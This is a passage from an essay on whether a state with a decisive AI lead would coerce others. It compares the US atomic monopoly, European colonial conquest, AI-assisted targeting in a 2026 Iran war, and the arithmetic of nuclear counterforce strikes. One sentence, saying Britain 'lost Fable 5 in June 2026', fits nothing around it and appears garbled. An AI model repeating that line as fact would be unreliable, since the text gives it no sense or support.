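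Scholars still argue about whether this amounted to calling for preventive war, a war started now to avoid a worse one later. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates a plain call for war from a threat of war, and divides threats by whether the person making them expects the other side to yield. He finds no plain call for war in Russell's writings. In a letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that an American war on Russia and a world empire based on the bomb might save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. Perkins classes Russell's public statements up to 1947 as threats that Russell expected to work. In March 1948 Russell declined to predict the Soviet answer, and in May he wrote privately that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

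Douglas Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war. He had argued earlier that an ultimatum demanding the end of a country's sovereignty hardly differs from a decision to attack it. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only its right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialism. But without arms it would have depended on the alliance's goodwill to keep its socialism or anything else. Perkins's moral distinction also rests on a forecast of Stalin's answer, which Russell gave up within months. The Spectator (1996) reports that when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it.

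In *Nuclear monopoly* (2000), George Quester takes seriously the argument that a preventive war fought with the crude atomic bombs of the 1940s might have prevented a later war in which both sides used far more powerful hydrogen bombs. According to *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, Quester's list of advocates includes Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard, the air force general Curtis LeMay and Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. Few of them argued for preventive war in public. Quester also doubts that victory would have settled the matter permanently, because the knowledge of how to build atomic bombs would have survived. The United States would have had to stop every other country from using that knowledge for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly.

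Perkins writes that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise atomic attacks in these years, but the plan Holloway describes begins with a Soviet offensive. A government may draw up such plans without meaning to start a war, and President Truman's administration rejected preventive war when officials raised it openly. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The following week Truman said on the radio that the United States did not believe in preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators.

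### Why Washington refused

The shortage of bombs is enough to explain American restraint until about 1948, because the United States would have lost western Europe in a war begun then, without defeating the Soviet Union. The shortage explains less in later years, since by the end of 1952 the United States had 841 bombs by the Department of Energy's count and the Soviet Union had perhaps 50. President Eisenhower's government still rejected preventive war in a 1954 policy paper, though by then the Soviet Union could have dropped atomic bombs on America's allies.

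Those allies had some say. Under the 1943 Quebec Agreement, the United States needed British consent to use the bomb against anyone else. Britain gave up this veto in January 1948, in a deal that also gave the Americans more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. But the American air force still needed British runways. The British government could have refused to let bombers take off for a war started by the United States, especially since Soviet aircraft would have bombed Britain in return. The hegemon's needs and the damage expected from war thus reinforced each other, because the countries that supplied the bases would also have suffered most from the fighting.

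American officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Groves expected up to twenty years. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency called mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expects many more years of safety has little reason to risk war. This helps explain why preventive war had so little appeal in 1946 or 1947, but it cannot explain why the administration still refused after the test.

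Quester puts most weight on the character of the country, arguing that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Truman expressed similar scruples in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, when military leaders asked him to transfer custody of the bombs from a civilian agency to the armed forces. He refused, telling them that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Yet Truman had approved the bombing of Hiroshima three years earlier, and American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo. His scruples evidently did not rule out killing civilians in a war already under way, so they count for more as an objection to starting one.

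NSC 68, a secret policy review of April 1950, gave both practical and moral reasons against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It estimated that such an attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and added that many Americans would find it repugnant. Both reasons supported the same policy, so officials in the monopoly years never had to choose between prudence and conscience.

### Does past restraint predict restraint with AI?

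Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on middle powers, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI is unlikely to let one state disarm another's nuclear forces. Asked whether a state that could do so would then impose its will, Winter-Levy pointed to the years when only the United States had the bomb. He said the country did not act on its advantage because ethical, political and international norms often keep states from using all their power. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a first strike, and they did not want another war or to look like the aggressor.

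Quester is probably right that such norms played a part, but the monopoly years are weak evidence of how strong they were. Suppose we initially think a government is equally likely to have been guided by scruples or only by expected gains and losses. If a scrupulous government would have refrained from war with a probability of 95%, and a calculating one with a probability of 80% because the war looked unpromising, then its restraint raises the probability that it had scruples only from 50% to about 54%. The early 1950s are better evidence, since war looked more winnable. If a calculating government would then have refrained with a probability of only 50%, and a scrupulous one still with 95%, the probability of scruples rises from 50% to about 66%. These numbers are made up, but similar ones would give the same comparison. Both periods also concern a single democracy, and Quester's explanation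 would offer no reassurance about a leading state that was not a democracy.

The norm that may have restrained Truman was against mass killing. An AI leader might be able to get its way with few or no deaths by disabling power grids, taking over communications, or offering technology that others could not refuse. Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for the bomb's weakness in coercion would also largely disappear, since such tools can seize or control things without destroying them, and a government could use them in disputes far smaller than a fight for survival. Winter-Levy points out that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam and the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority. Those wars are a good warning against treating better technology as decisive, but the United States had to occupy both places with soldiers whose deaths mattered to voters, and an AI leader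 with capable machines might not have to.

American planners in the 1940s doubted whether atomic bombing would work, even though they had seen the bomb used. A president told that an AI system had found every Chinese missile would have similar reason for caution, because, as Lalwani points out, a government cannot test a disarming strike in advance.

A shortage like that of the 1940s is less likely to restrain an AI leader. Each atomic bomb needed uranium or plutonium that took factories months to make, whereas a company can copy a trained model within hours and run many copies at once on the chips it used for training. The leader would still have to produce physical equipment that works, such as drones, sensors or missile defences, and that requires factories, testing and soldiers trained to use it.

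The length of the lead therefore matters less than whether it outlasts this conversion. The American monopoly lasted four years, but the United States needed about seven to build the arsenal that the air force had called ideal in 1945. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a state that relied on its models alone would have far less time than Truman. Its lead would have to widen, perhaps because AI systems took over AI research, or its AI would have to shorten the conversion drastically. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes usable power with how fast threatened states adapt. He expects military bureaucracies to be slow even if the technology advances quickly.

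Rivals may also find AI easier to copy than the bomb. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on an American design that the first Soviet bomb closely followed, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's parameters has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. According to an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, private companies and published models drive much of AI's progress, whereas the bomb's designers worked in isolation under government control.

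In the same article, Winter-Levy doubts that states will know when a rival has pulled ahead. American aircraft detected the Soviet test within days by collecting radioactive particles on filters, and some officials still refused to believe it. Stalin knew from Hiroshima that he needed a bomb, but a better AI model involves no explosion and releases no particles to collect. Winter-Levy notes that a state's adversaries might not notice a sudden improvement in how it analyses the intelligence it already collects, and would then have no reason to hurry their defences.

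The biggest difference may be in how the leader could keep its position. Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union found enough in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Once that effort and the Baruch Plan had failed, the United States could have prevented a Soviet bomb only by war. An AI leader could withhold chips, as Washington already does with China, and might be able to break into a rival's data centres and ruin its training runs without anyone being sure who had done it. Russell's ultimatum would then be far easier to carry out, because a refusal would no longer lead to millions of deaths and the loss of western Europe. However, the leader's strongest rivals would have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1948, so they could retaliate against an open attack, or sabotage they managed to trace, with far more than the army the Soviet Union had in Germany.

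## European colonial conquest, 1870 to 1914

Quester argued that a liberal democracy could not have started an atomic war in cold blood. But half a century before the atomic bomb, elected governments in Britain and France attacked many African and Asian states that posed no threat to them, and the United States conquered the Philippines between 1899 and 1902. Quester could answer that attitudes to conquest changed between 1900 and 1945. However, the colonial wars took far fewer of the attackers' lives and far less of their money than a war against Stalin would have, so they are better evidence of what strong states do when such losses no longer restrain them.

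Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and more than 84% in 1914, according to the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981), which counts the former colonies in the Americas. The political scientist Paul MacDonald puts the share that European powers controlled by the First World War at 40%, presumably because he leaves those countries out. On Headrick's figures, the European share grew only slightly faster after 1878 than before, by 0.47 percentage points a year against 0.41. The bigger change was in location, with much of the earlier gain coming from settlers spreading across Australia and North America and most of the later gain coming from Africa, which European states divided almost completely within about thirty years.

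Headrick attributes this partly to inventions. Quinine protected Europeans from malaria, steamboats carried them up rivers, and breech-loading rifles and later machine guns let small forces defeat large ones. He argues that such tools also influenced what governments wanted, because a conquest that had looked too expensive to consider became tempting once it was cheap. An analysis that assumes a hegemon's aims would stay the same may therefore underestimate the change AI would bring.

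### Omdurman and Adwa

In the 1880s, followers of Muhammad Ahmad, a Sudanese religious leader known as the Mahdi, drove the Egyptians out of Sudan and founded their own state. Britain, which occupied Egypt, sent an army under General Herbert Kitchener up the Nile in 1896 to retake Sudan. On 2 September 1898, between 35,000 and 50,000 Mahdists attacked this army across open ground near Omdurman. Many had spears or old guns, while Kitchener's army had modern rifles, machine guns, artillery and gunboats. About 12,000 Mahdists were killed and 13,000 wounded. Kitchener lost 48 of his nearly 26,000 men. The Mahdist ruler escaped, but a smaller force killed him a year later, losing three men.

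Distance was a harder problem for Kitchener than the enemy. His engineers had to lay more than 200 miles of railway across the desert to supply the advance, and the Egyptian treasury paid most of the cost.

Britain had ordered the first stage of this campaign less than two weeks after Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa on 1 March 1896. One aim was to draw the Mahdists away from an Italian garrison. Italy and Ethiopia had quarrelled over a treaty of 1889. Its Italian text obliged Emperor Menelik II to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, whereas the Amharic text only allowed him to. When he refused to accept a protectorate, Italy tried to impose one by force. At Adwa it had at most 18,000 men, many of them Eritreans, against at least 73,000 Ethiopians. About 6,000 of Italy's men died and nearly 4,000 were captured. Between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians died. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's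 independence but kept its colony in Eritrea.

Over several years, Menelik had bought many rifles from French traders on the Red Sea coast, received others from Russia, and got thousands from Italy itself while it still hoped to make him a client. France and Russia had their own reasons for wanting Italy and Britain to fail in the region. The rifles were about as good as the ones the Italians carried at Adwa, and no supplier could disable them after the sale. Menelik had two advantages that Britain lacked when it lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

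Other African rulers also tried to acquire modern guns. In West Africa, Samori Touré bought repeating rifles through the British colony of Sierra Leone and used them against the French for years. But in 1890 the European powers agreed in Brussels to restrict arms sales across most of tropical Africa, and the British increasingly enforced the agreement. Touré's smiths copied his rifles by hand but could not make enough, and the French captured him in 1898. The Mahdists had no foreign supplier and made poor ammunition for guns they had captured.

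Rifles alone do not explain Ethiopia's survival. In January 1879 a Zulu army armed mainly with spears killed more than 1,300 British and allied soldiers at Isandlwana, but Britain sent reinforcements and burned the Zulu capital within six months. Italy made peace after its defeat at Adwa in 1896. Its prime minister, Francesco Crispi, fell from power within days of the battle, and another campaign would have meant crossing mountains to fight an emperor whose regional rulers had stayed loyal. Emperor Tewodros II had lacked that loyalty in 1868, when rebels helped a British expedition that took his fortress at Magdala and lost only two men. By 1896 Ethiopia could buy arms from competing suppliers (exit), its regions were united against the invader (a rough equivalent of balancing), and it could inflict heavy losses on an invader. Its neighbours usually lacked at least one of these advantages.

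Ethiopia lost the first check when its suppliers began to cooperate. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed on their interests in the country without consulting Menelik. In 1935, as Italy prepared to invade again, Britain and France refused to sell arms to either side, which mainly hurt Ethiopia because Italy made its own. Italy then conquered the country with aircraft and poison gas. A state with decisive AI superiority would not need other suppliers to cooperate, because none of them could sell a weaker state anything that would stop it.

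### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Of the 25,800 men in Kitchener's army, 17,600 were Egyptian or Sudanese, and a largely Sudanese brigade did some of the hardest fighting at Omdurman. The historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire on such facts, arguing in *Non-European foundations of European imperialism* (1972) that European expansion also depended on the people it subjected. Until then, most historians had explained imperialism from the European side, as Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues recount in *Cooperation and Empire*.

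Robinson argued that European governments would spend little on distant colonies, so the men they sent had to find most of their soldiers, taxes and information locally. They could get these only through people who already had some authority, such as chiefs, landlords and merchants. Those people cooperated for their own reasons, such as defeating a rival or keeping an estate, and they were useful only as long as their own followers obeyed them. If the Europeans demanded too much, their collaborators lost their followers and the Europeans lost control of the district. So the collaborators could bargain over the terms of colonial rule but could not prevent it. He thought the empires ended when they ran out of willing collaborators.

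British rule in India illustrates the theory well. In the late nineteenth century the Indian Civil Service ran the government with about a thousand senior members, nearly all of them British. The country had close to 300 million people, or about 300,000 for each of these officials. About a quarter of the population lived under Indian princes whom the British left on their thrones. India had 310,000 police in 1920, but in 1924 the imperial service that commanded them had posts for only 743 officers, and Indians held 77 of those posts. In 1914 the army had about two Indian soldiers for each British soldier stationed in the country. About one and a half million men served in the army during the First World War.

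This dependence was dangerous. According to Macmillan's textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*, the rebellion of 1857 began after the army issued a cartridge greased with cow and pig fat, which offended both Hindu and Muslim soldiers. The British lost control of much of northern India and recovered it with the help of Sikh and Gurkha troops. Afterwards they raised the share of British soldiers and kept most of the artillery out of Indian hands. In 1909 Mohandas Gandhi argued in *Hind Swaraj* that the English held India only because Indians kept them there, which is close to what Havel later wrote about his greengrocer. Gandhi's campaigns of non-cooperation put the idea into practice.

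Collaboration gave colonial subjects less protection than this might suggest. Bührer and colleagues stress that coercion and cooperation often went together, because the colonial state usually tried to force people who refused to cooperate. The benefits also went mostly to those who did the bargaining. Ghulam Husain Khan, an official from a family that had served India's Mughal rulers, offered his services to the British in the 1770s and wrote that their misgovernment was draining Bengal of its wealth. He did not expect them to learn enough about the country to govern it well. In Pettit's terms, a prince or a clerk had some control over British power, while most villagers had hardly any.

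### Weapons or local allies

If Europeans needed this much local help, their weapons may explain less than Omdurman suggests. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, thinks that Europeans succeeded between 1450 and 1750 by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. He is disputing the older military revolution thesis, which Kinkel (2019) summarises in a review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*. According to that thesis, guns and new fortresses forced European rulers to raise larger armies, and larger bureaucracies to run them, and Europeans then used these armies to conquer the world. Sharman replies that the expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas had none of the features that defined this revolution.

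Sharman's argument concerns the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. According to StrategyPage's review of his book, he accepts that in the nineteenth century industry, better weapons and medicine gave Europeans control of most of the globe, though for barely a century. His argument is therefore weak evidence against Headrick's account of the conquest of Africa.

MacDonald's *Networks of Domination* (2014) challenges the view that weapons explain conquest even in the nineteenth century. He studied British conquests in India, South Africa and Nigeria and asked why some were easy and others disastrous. He found that conquest was easiest where the invader had long-standing ties with local elites and those elites had few ties with one another, because the invader could then find reliable allies and its opponents could not organise. Ethiopia fits this theory in both 1868 and 1896.

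Three scholars tested MacDonald's argument in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015). One of them, Peter Liberman, noted that nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, just after Western armies had acquired much better rifles that were slow to spread elsewhere. He could not think of any change in social ties at that time large enough to explain the surge. He also thinks the exception at Adwa supports his explanation, because Menelik had an unusually large stock of modern rifles. MacDonald replied that ties matter because nobody can create them quickly. That helps to explain why some countries fell more easily than others, but ties that change slowly are unlikely to have caused a sudden surge.

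The two explanations fit together if weapons determined when Europeans could conquer and local allies determined how difficult each conquest was. Michael Neiberg, another of the reviewers, also wanted historians to study how the two reinforced each other. MacDonald's modern case is the American invasion of Iraq. A large technological lead let American forces defeat the Iraqi army within weeks, and social ties played no part. But that lead did not give them the local knowledge they needed to govern. They knew few people in the country, relied on exiles who had lost touch with it, and disbanded the army that might have helped them keep order. Violence fell after September 2006, when they began to pay Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province.

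### Rule without collaborators

Robinson's theory covers only human collaborators, so we can only infer from it whether a conqueror would still need them if machines could do their work. MacDonald, as quoted by McAllister and colleagues, holds that collaborators are "not important in and of themselves" and matter because they help conquerors. They mostly provide information about who is resisting, local soldiers to fight the resisters, and revenue to pay for it all. AI systems that translated every language, read most messages, assessed taxes and directed armed drones could supply much of this. An occupier could then do without most of its clerks and police, and if its machines reliably obeyed it, it would not need to fear a mutiny like the one in India in 1857. If machines could also run the mines and farms, it would not depend on local labour either.

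Iraq gives some reason to doubt that AI could replace local leaders. The United States had drones and could intercept phone calls there, yet it learned more from tribal leaders who knew which families were hiding fighters. Some of what such leaders know may never appear in any message. A chief's followers may also obey him out of habit or respect, and a machine could not easily take over that authority. But an occupier needs willing obedience mainly because forcing people to obey is expensive, and cheap surveillance and policing would make it less so.

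In a few colonies, the conquerors had less need of the people they conquered. Settlers in Australia and North America brought their own labour and mainly wanted land. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that such colonies therefore tended to remove the inhabitants instead of governing them. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the Herero rebelled in January 1904. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, argued against destroying them because the colony needed them as herders and labourers. In October General Lothar von Trotha, who had taken command, ordered his troops to shoot Herero men and drive women and children into the desert. The chancellor objected partly because the order would damage the colony's economy, and Berlin cancelled it in December, but tens of thousands had died or would soon die in the desert and in labour camps. The need for Herero labour was only a weak check on the killing,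 and a ruler whose machines did the work would have no such need.

A hegemon with decisive AI superiority might not want to govern other countries, and leaving their governments in place would be less trouble than replacing them. The British left the Indian princes in place partly because they could not have governed the princes' lands without them. If AI could administer a country without local help, a government in the princes' position could no longer bargain by withholding its cooperation. No conqueror between 1870 and 1914 could do this. Even after their victory at Omdurman, the British needed Sudanese soldiers and Egyptian clerks to hold Sudan.

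## The cost of war against an AI leader

Kitchener lost 48 men in his victory at Omdurman in 1898, and a government that can win with so few deaths has little reason to avoid war. A large enough lead in AI might let a country win some wars with so few deaths again. The Iran war of 2026 gives an early indication, because the United States used its leading AI companies' products to choose targets in a much poorer country that had no nuclear weapons. Iran still made the war expensive, and nine months later the United States had no settlement.

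### AI in the Iran war

The first American and Israeli strikes, on 28 February, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes the war as the first in which the American military used frontier AI on such a scale.

The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in one picture of the battlefield. It then suggests targets in order of importance and a unit to attack each one. It has included Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in March over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, however, and other companies took its place. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of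 AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said such tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Most of the praise comes from people who run the system or sell it, and an air force that large would have hit thousands of targets without it. Speed also did not correct bad information. On the first day an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a base, had long been a school. Officials blamed human error, and AI's part in the strike remains uncertain. But officers who review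 hundreds of targets a day have less time to notice that a map is out of date.

### What the war cost and what it obtained

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

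The fighting has stopped and restarted several times. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks failed within days and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. On 18 June an interim agreement took effect and Washington lifted the blockade (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026). Oil prices fell to their pre-war level a week later (Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle, *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds*, 2026). Recovery was still fragile, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* lists transit fees, sea mines, billions of dollars of damage and deep mistrust among the obstacles. The agreement collapsed on 8 July, and a second American blockade began six days later. By August, neither of the two main diplomatic efforts had produced a lasting agreement (Al-Monitor, *Another US-Iran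 truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). On 1 December talks were still deadlocked, the American navy was escorting tankers and Iran was reporting that ships had struck mines (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

Oil rose above $110 a barrel in October, then fell by about 20% in November because Gulf producers kept shipping despite the danger, according to International Business Times Australia's *Oil Prices Jump Over $1*. Pan (2026) reported in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* that Gulf oil exports in November stayed above 80% of their pre-war level. Ship traffic through the strait recovered much less and was about 65% below normal in the week to 18 November, according to figures in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. Exports can hold up better than ship traffic because some Gulf oil leaves by pipelines that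 avoid the strait and a few large tankers carry a lot of it.

The Pentagon put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November, or only about 0.15% of a year's American national income. Americans also paid higher fuel prices, and the Republicans lost control of Congress that month, which many commentators partly blamed on the war. Iran itself imposed nearly all of these costs, and Spain's refusal to let the United States use its bases added little.

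According to the American War Department, Cooper told the Senate that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. They certainly did enormous damage. The economic pressure may also be working. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that the Treasury claims Iran has loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August, and that an American official thinks time now favours the United States.

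But the Islamic Republic survived, with Khamenei's son as supreme leader. In April Trump said that Iran had agreed to hand over its enriched uranium. The American Conservative's *Ceasefire Day 11* reports that Iran's foreign ministry contradicted him the next day. On 4 December the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council wrote that the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, another Saudi-owned newspaper, Iran has not published the full list, but officials have mentioned an end to sanctions and the blockade, the return of frozen assets, and compensation.

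Iran can also still threaten to escalate. Its armed forces chief said on 2 December that Iran would target oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked its energy infrastructure, according to Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026).

### Why faster targeting did not open the strait

AI helped American forces decide what to bomb, but keeping a shipping lane open is a different problem because Iran needs only an occasional success with cheap weapons to frighten shipowners and insurers. The Washington Institute, a research group, counted 33 Iranian attacks on ships in November. About 3,000 ships a month used the strait before the war, so traffic 65% below normal would mean about 1,050 a month, or one attack for every 32 passages. This figure is rough because it applies one week's traffic to a whole month. A navy might call the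 resulting 3% failure rate excellent, but a crew would not, since a tanker making one round trip a month could expect an attack within about sixteen months.

To remove this cost, an AI leader would have to find and stop almost every mine, drone and small boat. Large numbers of cheap autonomous minesweepers and interceptors might do that, but nobody has shown that they can. If they did, oil prices would give American voters much less reason to oppose such a war, and Iran's geography would protect it much less. An AI leader is also vulnerable because it depends on data centres, some of them in the Gulf, that are large and cannot be moved. It could keep its most important ones at home, out of range of a country like Iran but not of a state with intercontinental missiles.

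The American lead in AI in 2026 was far from decisive, so the war is poor evidence about what a much larger lead would do. It does count against the idea that having the best AI models is enough for a state to get its way, because the United States had them and is still negotiating over a strait.

### The second strike

Iran could raise American fuel prices but not destroy American cities. Nuclear states protect their second strike, or ability to retaliate, by keeping some missiles in hardened underground silos, moving others around on trucks, or hiding them in submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an attacker that could not destroy or intercept all these weapons might still cut the communications leaders use to order a launch.

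Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that disarming a nuclear state was becoming easier even without advanced AI. Counterforce means attacking the other side's weapons instead of its cities. They wrote that more accurate missiles had made hardened silos vulnerable, and that better sensors and data processing were making mobile weapons easier to find. They concluded that arsenals were less secure than most people assumed and warned against cutting them further.

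Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI could go much further. The technologies for a disarming attack, such as more surveillance satellites and better missile defences, are already known but too expensive or too slow to build at the necessary scale. AI that did most of the research and engineering might make them far cheaper. Pimpale sets the scenario in the mid-2030s, thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it, and estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare. Missile defence matters most, because even a very good attack would probably miss some weapons. The United States has only 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55% chance of success, which Pimpale calls grossly inadequate.

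More accurate weapons could also weaken the norm against mass killing that may have restrained Truman. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could use much smaller warheads and perhaps reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. A government might then be more willing to consider an attack, even though it would be no easier technically.

Winter-Levy doubts that AI could find every weapon at the same moment. The oceans are vast and noisy, seawater blocks most signals, and submarines are built to be silent. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would ruin the attack. The defender would also respond, for instance with decoys and jamming. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty more years. But Winter-Levy concedes that the United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for parts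 of the Cold War, so an attacker might again get a temporary opportunity.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines without network connections, so nobody can hack them directly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an advanced AI might attack the systems that carry launch orders. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks dozens of warheads would probably still be able to retaliate even against an early superintelligence.

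The two sides disagree mainly about who would adapt faster. Pimpale argues that a state with better AI would improve its methods of attack faster than the other could improve its defences. But the defender can start with measures that need little research, such as putting more submarines to sea, moving its mobile missiles out of their garrisons and building decoys, while the attacker has to build, launch and test new hardware. Pimpale also accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up this work. The doubters have the better argument if the attacker needs two years or more and the defender notices, but a weaker one if the preparations stay secret or AI shortens them to months. Lalwani herself says that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation.

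Pimpale points out that a state could hide its preparations until it struck, or show them openly and hope that its rival would give in without a fight. Hidden preparations leave the defender less time to respond, but they cannot support a threat because the rival doesn't know about them. A hegemon that wanted obedience instead of war would have to reveal at least part of its ability and then maintain it while its rivals worked on countermeasures.

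### The odds of a perfect strike

Some simple arithmetic shows how good the attack would have to be. Suppose that the victim has *N* warheads and that the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average *N*(1 − *p*) warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, or *p*^*N*. For 100 warheads this gives:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
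|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, at least one will survive almost two times out of three. Even at 99.9%, the attacker runs a one in ten risk of retaliation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025. Against that many, with a 99.9% chance of destroying each, the chance that none survives is 55%, down from 90% against 100 warheads. To get back to 90%, the attacker could miss only one warhead in about 5,700 on average.

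Missile defence reduces the share of warheads that an attacker must destroy before launch. If the attacker destroys 99% of them and its defences stop 90% of the rest, each warhead has one chance in a thousand of getting through, the same as if the attacker had destroyed 99.9% and had no defences. This is why Pimpale puts so much weight on missile defence.

The table assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others. In reality warheads share submarines, bases, software and communications, so many may survive or fail together. Suppose 100 warheads are spread evenly over five submarines, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each submarine. Five warheads still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now 77% instead of 0.6%. If the attacker misses even one submarine, though, at least 20 warheads survive. Shared dependencies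 can therefore help an attacker, so defenders have good reason to own several kinds of weapon that do not share a weakness.

Linked failures can also spoil an attack that looks nearly perfect. Suppose the 99.9% figure holds only if the attacker's information is sound, and there is a 5% chance that a shared error, such as an outdated map like the one of Minab, cuts it to 80% for every warhead at once. The chance that no warhead survives falls only from 90% to 86%, but the average number of survivors rises from 0.1 to about 1.1, because one time in twenty about 20 warheads survive. An adviser who reported only the chance of complete success would leave out most of the danger.

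### Why leaders might refuse good odds

Kennedy faced a smaller version of this choice during the Cuban missile crisis. On 21 October 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the air force could destroy at best 90% of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to notes of the meeting, officials thought they had probably found no more than 60% of the missiles on the island, so an attack might have missed almost half. Kennedy kept to the blockade he already favoured, though he had other reasons too.

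Leaders would also have to trust the estimate. If a president is told that the chance of destroying each of 100 warheads is 99.9%, but thinks there is one chance in five that the true figure is 95%, the chance of destroying them all falls from about 90% to about 73%. A government that was getting steadily richer and stronger through AI would also have less reason to gamble, since it could wait.

Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state achieve its aims with negligible losses. With only a decisive advantage, a leader might be certain to defeat China and still expect to lose some cities, or miss out on trade and growth while it fought. The prospect of such losses might still restrain the leader, so a weaker state would be at its mercy only once the leader's advantage was overwhelming.

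### What a partial loss of deterrence would do

A leader might benefit from better defences without ever launching a first strike. Winter-Levy explains that when nuclear states confront each other, the side willing to run the greater risk of war tends to win, and that side is often the one that cares more about the dispute. He gives the example of Russia, which can still limit American pressure with an economy about a fifteenth the size of America's.

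In a simple model of such a contest, each state compares what it would lose by giving way, *s*, with what it would lose in a nuclear war, *C*. If standing firm brings a probability *p* of war, the expected loss is *p* × *C*, so the state should give way once *p* exceeds *s*/*C*. Suppose a weaker state has 5 units at stake because the dispute concerns its own territory, the leader has 2, and each would lose 100 in a war. The weaker state will bear a 5% risk of war and the leader only 2%, so the leader gives way first. If missile defences reduce the leader's loss in a war to 20, it will bear a 10% risk, and the weaker state gives way first. This happens even though the leader has not disarmed anybody and would still lose ten times its stake in a war.

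Weaker nuclear states would react before this happened. Goldstein and Salib list dangerous steps they might take, such as letting more officers order a launch or building systems that launch automatically unless someone intervenes. A state could even threaten to detonate its stockpile on its own territory and so wreck the climate, which no missile defence could prevent. Considering narrower military uses of AI, Horowitz predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to put AI into its nuclear systems in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. He recalls that in 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated it as a malfunction. A state that feared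 for its arsenal might leave less room for that kind of human judgment.

An AI leader that weakened its rivals' deterrents could face a smaller risk of deliberate retaliation but a larger risk of accidental war. Horowitz expects people to overrate new technology at first and to underrate it later, once it has improved. In the first stage, a leader could start a war because it wrongly believed it could win with few losses. Deterrence would then fail even though the rival's missiles still worked.

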